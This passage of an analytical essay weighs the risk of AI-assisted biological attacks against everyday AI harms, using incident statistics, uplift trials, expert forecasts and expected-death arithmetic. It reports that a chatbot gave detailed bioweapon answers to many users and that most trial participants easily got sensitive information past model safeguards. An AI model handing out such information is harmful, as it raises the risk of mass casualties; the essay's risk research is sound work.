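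If this account is right, someone has used AI in an attempted biological attack. The alleged plan was mass poisoning, but the attempt was far from succeeding. It is unclear whether the chatbot supplied anything that the search engines did not. Because ricin doesn't spread from person to person, the plot could not have started a pandemic.

### What three quiet years can rule out

Suppose that three comparable years pass without a single AI-assisted biological attack. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, called the rule of three. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e⁻ʳⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the silence, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

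e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Comparable years with no event | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 a year |
| 10 | 1 every 3 years or so |
| 30 | 1 every 10 years |
| 300 | 1 every 100 years |

Three years without an attack therefore rule out only an average of much more than one attack a year. To show with the same confidence that attacks happen less than once a century, analysts would need 300 years without one.

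The evidence is even weaker for catastrophes. Suppose one estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 1% a year and another is 0.01%. The first implies a 97% chance of three years without one, and the second a 99.97% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, so three years without such a pandemic give almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other, even though they differ by a factor of 100.

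Even if none of the 200 incidents that Marchal and colleagues reviewed had involved biology, the true share among the misuse reported at that time could still have been as high as 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence). This assumes that the incidents were a random sample.

The hardest part of this estimate is deciding which past period is comparable to the present. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can't give the same assurance about its current models. If only the last six months are comparable to the present, the upper bound rises to six attacks a year. Past rates could also overestimate future ones, because companies have put stronger safeguards on their newest models.

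The record for ricin is longer. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude preparations. With 40 comparable attempts, the upper bound on the chance that one causes mass casualties is about 7.5%. This record is useful evidence that such plots usually fail, but nearly all of it predates chatbots and none of it concerns a contagious agent.

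### Attempts that never reach a database

The rule of three assumes that observers would notice every event. If the public learns of only one attempt in ten, three years without a reported attempt are compatible with about ten attempts a year.

Some evidence suggests that companies know about much more than they publish. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation from July, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and that the chatbot had given detailed answers. Asking for this information is not the same as attempting an attack, and some of these users may have been novelists, students or people testing the safeguards. But a database built on public reports had little chance of including any of these cases until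 a newspaper investigated.

Even the companies may not see other attempts. Alexe points out that people can run open models on their own computers, where no provider sees the conversation. People would notice a large outbreak but might not recognize its cause. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of the mosquito-borne virus in its first case would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

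### Present harms first, or too little evidence to rank

The case for putting present harms first is strong where frequency is the right measure. Fraud has real victims, and investigators can learn from hundreds of examples. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud's share of recorded incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The databases may also understate everyday harms. The tracker rates individual incidents, so it misses damage that builds up across many events, such as job losses. A single entry about a biased algorithm may also cover harm to thousands of people.

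Incident counts are a poor guide to harms that come mostly from one rare event. A list of new pandemics started in 2011 would still have been empty at the end of 2018, even though the world was vulnerable to one. COVID-19 appeared a year later and killed millions of people.

The better reading depends on the kind of biological attack. Small poisonings would be fairly frequent and visible if AI had already made them easy, so the scarcity of known cases is modest evidence that it has not. An engineered pandemic might be a once-in-a-century event even if AI had made it several times more likely, so the absence of one from incident databases is almost no evidence about whether AI has raised the risk.

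## Controlled trials, forecasts and expected deaths

Few cases of AI-assisted biological misuse have been recorded, so its expected harm has to be estimated from other evidence. Controlled trials test how much AI adds to what a would-be attacker can do, and forecasts estimate how likely an epidemic is and how many people it might kill. On this evidence, biological misuse ranks above many everyday harms if an epidemic would kill millions of people, but it may not if an epidemic would kill 100,000.

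### Planning studies from 2024

The first well-known experiments tested attack planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the US policy research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 groups of three people plan a biological attack. Some groups had the internet and one of two language models, and others had only the internet. Groups with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only groups, and groups with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

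OpenAI's test of GPT-4, which NIST and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interpreted very differently, involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. A random half of each group could use GPT-4. Participants with access scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These results are weak evidence in either direction. With only 15 groups, RAND could have detected only a large effect, and its participants used public models that sometimes refused to answer. A real attacker would also need more than a written plan. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either study as conclusive. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found the wider literature immature and often speculative.

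### Novices at a computer

By 2025, AI models were outscoring most specialists on biology tests, so researchers wanted to know whether beginners could use that knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of problems to solve on a computer. One group could switch between several leading AI models, while the comparison group had the internet without AI.

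The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices could have gotten more out of them.

The comparison with experts is a little unfair because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The study was also partly, not fully, randomized. Ten participants without a technical background alternated in a fixed pattern between working with and without AI, while 47 with programming experience worked under only one condition. Still, an effect this large is hard to attribute to the design alone.

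Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. This is a self-report from people who had permission to ask, and companies have since strengthened their safeguards. Still, it suggests that the refusals in the RAND study are a poor guide to what a persistent user could get.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical laboratory work. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They spent up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not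 cause disease. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI.

Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

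The other results lean toward a modest benefit from AI. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But they came to see AI as less helpful over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

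One 2026 study found a fourfold gain in work done at the computer, and the other found a small, uncertain gain in laboratory work. The two studies used many of the same models, so the difference mostly reflects the kind of work.

The trial's relevance to a real attack is harder to judge. The tasks were easier than a real attack because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, might be more motivated than a student paid by the hour, and could have more training. In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors points out that the trial covers only one threat, that of novices using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Testing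 whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder.

Zhang and colleagues mention Anthropic's own trials, which found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons and contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

### Wrong advice in the 2025 trial

The models in the laboratory trial are now old, and part of their failure to help novices had little to do with the novices' manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on a design step done on a computer before the laboratory work begins.

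The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that inexperience in the laboratory was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 had a design that could have worked, which raises the laboratory success rate to 41%.

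People who got the design right may also have been the more careful workers, so some caution is in order. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift. METR counted four new frontier models released while the original trial was running, and proposes new trials every six months.

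### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Trials measure skill, but estimating the yearly chance of an epidemic also requires judgment about how many people would try to cause one and what would stop them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The last column below shows the median expert's probability multiplied by 100,000, which is the minimum number of expected deaths that probability implies.

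| Scenario | Median expert's chance for 2028 | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around their models' protections, and a law requiring firms that make custom DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts judged that these would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The forecasts therefore support both concern about biological misuse and optimism about reducing it, roughly equally.

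The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study describes the superforecasters' answers as similar to the experts'. Both groups believed that safeguards could nearly cancel the added risk, and both underestimated how quickly AI would advance. Most participants did not expect a model to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

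Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The samples differed, and the new definition also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but the forecasters as a group still did not raise their estimates to the 1.5% that the earlier answers, taken literally, implied. This may be because people who imagine an AI that can beat the best virologists picture much broader progress than a test score.

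Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% for the AI group, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them are statistically uncertain, but knowing virology evidently did not help much in predicting what beginners would do.

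Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they said, the risk would be 0.7%. They thus expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only about double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because skill is one of several obstacles.

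All these probabilities include attacks that don't involve AI and accidents such as laboratory leaks, so none of them is a forecast of AI-assisted biological misuse alone.

### Engineered pathogens in the 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters had disagreed far more about the worst cases. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports the medians for engineered pathogens up to 2100:

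| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The gap grows from a factor of about 2.5 in the first row to 100 in the last. Only seven of the experts completed the final survey that covered the last two outcomes, and the organizers recruited partly among people who study existential risk, so the experts' column may not reflect the views of the field as a whole.

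The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median forecast for the number of biological weapons attacks by 2050 that would kill over 100,000 people was zero, both for states and for other groups. The superforecasters predicted 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimates to specific routes to disaster, or may have had in mind a route that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The later end date for the engineered-pathogen questions could also explain some of the inconsistency.

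The tournament's most important result for the rank of biology is that every group considered a biological catastrophe less likely than one caused by AI or nuclear weapons, even though the forecasters were judging only catastrophes. The result has two limitations. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared, and an AI-assisted pandemic could arguably count under AI as well as biology.

### Where the ranking flips

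The arithmetic behind the claim that biology deserves priority is short. If AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 100,000 people, it adds at least 1,000 expected deaths a year:

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

Both factors could be wrong by a lot, and the product changes in proportion to each.

| Added yearly chance | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
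|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 points | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a frequent misuse of AI kills 2,000 people every year, a few at a time. Biological misuse causes more expected deaths if the annual chance of an epidemic that AI adds, multiplied by the death toll, exceeds 2,000. The added chance would have to exceed two percentage points for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, but only 0.02 points for one that kills 10 million, about the toll of COVID-19.

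The 2025 forecasts rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. If an event kills 100,000 people, the minimum toll in the forecasts, that increase adds 1,200 expected deaths, fewer than the frequent harm causes. If it kills a million, the increase adds 12,000, six times as many as the frequent harm. The forecasts therefore don't settle which harm ranks higher, because they specify a minimum death toll but not an average.

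Average expected deaths could be far above the minimum of 300 a year from the 2025 baseline. The superforecasters' 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 comes to at least 6.4 million expected deaths, or about 80,000 a year. Most of the expected harm from engineered pathogens, with or without AI, may therefore come from outcomes that forecasters think very unlikely and disagree about most.

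In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to fill in the missing steps for one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many of them would attempt an attack and avoid detection, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. It compares the present with a future in which AI coaches beginners through both the laboratory work and the planning.

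| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year | 90% range for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Righetti, with AI coaching | 1.0% | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% | 2,000 | 100 to 68,000 |
| Reviewers, with AI coaching | 0.6% | 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. Under either set of central estimates, an AI coach would add enough expected deaths to rank this one kind of attack above the hypothetical frequent harm, but at the low end of the ranges it would not.

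In Righetti's model, risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people, whereas the 2023 overview treated the two as proportional. AI coaching raises the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the chance of an epidemic only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable are less likely than biologists with doctorates to try to cause one.

The coaching scenario is hypothetical and requires, among other things, a trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not raise the share of people who completed all three central tasks. However, the upper end of the confidence interval was a ratio of 2.62. At that ratio, a 6.6% success rate would rise to about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. The trial suggests that an effect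 of that size is unlikely for mid-2025 models but does not rule it out, and it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

The comparisons so far count only deaths. Most everyday AI harms are not fatal, so comparing them with biological misuse requires a dollar value per death, and published values differ enormously. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. The severity scale in the Delphi study implies $100,000 each. At Righetti's rate, a hypothetical fraud problem that costs $10 billion a year is as bad as 1,200 deaths, which equals the minimum from the 2025 forecasts. At the Delphi study's rate, it is as bad as 100,000 deaths, and biological misuse would be worse only if the epidemic killed more than 8 million people.

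### Time horizons and extra weight on extreme losses

A longer time horizon makes a rare event more likely to happen but does not by itself change the ranking, because expected deaths from the rare event and the frequent harm grow by the same factor. With a constant yearly risk of 1.5%, the chance of at least one epidemic is 6% over a four-year term of office and 36% over 30 years. The time horizon does affect incentives, since a politician who ignores the risk will probably leave office before an epidemic happens.

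The ranking of two risks can depend on the period covered if one of them is growing. Suppose AI adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic with a million deaths in the first year, and this addition grows by 0.05 points each year, while a more frequent harm causes 2,000 deaths a year. Over five years, the epidemic accounts for 7,500 expected deaths and the frequent harm for 10,000. Over ten years, the epidemic accounts for 27,500 and the frequent harm for 20,000. A survey covering five years and a forecasting tournament that runs to 2100 could therefore rank the same two risks differently even if their participants agreed on the facts. Effective safeguards would counter this shift by reducing the epidemic risk.

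Some people think a loss of a million lives at once is worse than a million separate deaths, because it could also bring down hospitals, food supplies and governments. One way to express this is to raise each year's death toll to the power 1.2 before multiplying by the probability, so that a loss ten times as large counts about 16 times as much. The added yearly chance at which biological misuse overtakes 2,000 deaths a year then falls:

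| Deaths in an epidemic | Deaths weighted equally | Extra weight on large losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 points | 0.9 points |
| 1 million | 0.2 points | 0.06 points |
| 10 million | 0.02 points | 0.004 points |

With this weighting, the 1.2 points from the 2025 forecasts put biology ahead even at the minimum toll. The exponent is a value judgment, and someone who counts every death equally will set it at 1. Anyone who uses a higher exponent should state it separately from the probability, so that readers can tell whether a high ranking reflects a belief that an attack is likely or a strong aversion to disasters.

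### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. The forecasts support this argument. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of estimates of the risk of a large outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. In the 2025 study, the median expert gave a higher risk if AI matched virologists on a test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. That is backwards if success in the laboratory is harder to achieve than success on the test. Models also passed the test sooner than forecasters expected and helped beginners less than they expected.

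Surveys that ask similar questions can also produce very different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of any AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The Delphi study's experts gave 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks alone over about the same period. The two may define catastrophe differently, but that seems unlikely to account for all of a 70-fold difference.

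More forecasting may not solve this problem. On the institute's new dashboard, described in *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a group of AI models update their probabilities every week, including some for biological risk. The institute says the best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters. But Williams notes that the superforecasters' record comes largely from short-run questions, and nobody knows how well such skill carries over to events decades away. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is similarly concerned with the gap between tests of AI models and estimates of real-world risk.

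There is still a good case for a narrower use of the numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study, acknowledges the disagreement within the 2022 tournament but relies on its forecasts on the grounds that they are probably the best that exist. Righetti argues that people will have to make high-stakes decisions about AI under uncertainty that more research can't remove. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to pay for DNA screening.

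A rough estimate is often enough for such a decision. The median expert estimated that safeguards would reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. That would save at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth about $7 billion at Righetti's rate. If the experts overstated the reduction tenfold, the safeguards would still be worth $700 million a year, and if they overstated it by a factor of 200, $35 million. An inexpensive measure would be worth its cost at all three values, while a very expensive one would not be at most of them, so the quality of the forecast affects the decision only for measures in between.

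Ranking biological misuse above another harm requires a more precise estimate than justifying precautions does, because the estimate has to be higher than the other harm's. With a 200-fold spread, the range may well include values both above and below that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against ranking AI risks than against taking precautions.

The newer trials have one advantage over the forecasts, which is that their results can prove people wrong. Forecasters' estimates narrowed noticeably after they saw the laboratory results and one another's answers. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and the trial tested only one step in the chain, but experts had disagreed a great deal about that step beforehand. The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report, is also an author of the 2025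 forecasting study and a senior author of the laboratory trial.

### Counting only the risk that AI adds

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that an assessment should count only marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This standard is fair, and it excludes the 0.3% baseline from any ranking of AI risks, because the baseline consists of accidents and attacks that forecasters expect without further progress in AI. Righetti's estimate falls from 14,000 expected deaths to 12,000. In the 2025 forecasts, the added risk with safeguards in place is only 0.1 percentage points, or at least 100 expected deaths a year.

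The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models added little risk when used by untrained people. Someone who counts only demonstrated added risk could reasonably have ranked biological misuse low in the summer of 2025. The case for ranking it higher now rests on the models' improvement since then, the large gains on computer-based tasks, and the possibility that AI helps trained biologists more than beginners. No public trial on the scale of Active Site's has tested that last possibility in a laboratory.

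The same standard applies to the other harms in the comparison, so only the fraud that AI adds counts against it. If AI accounts for a tenth of the hypothetical $10 billion in fraud, its share is equivalent to 120 deaths at Righetti's rate. An added risk of 0.12 percentage points for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would match that. Subtracting the baseline for epidemics but not for fraud would make the ranking depend on inconsistent accounting.
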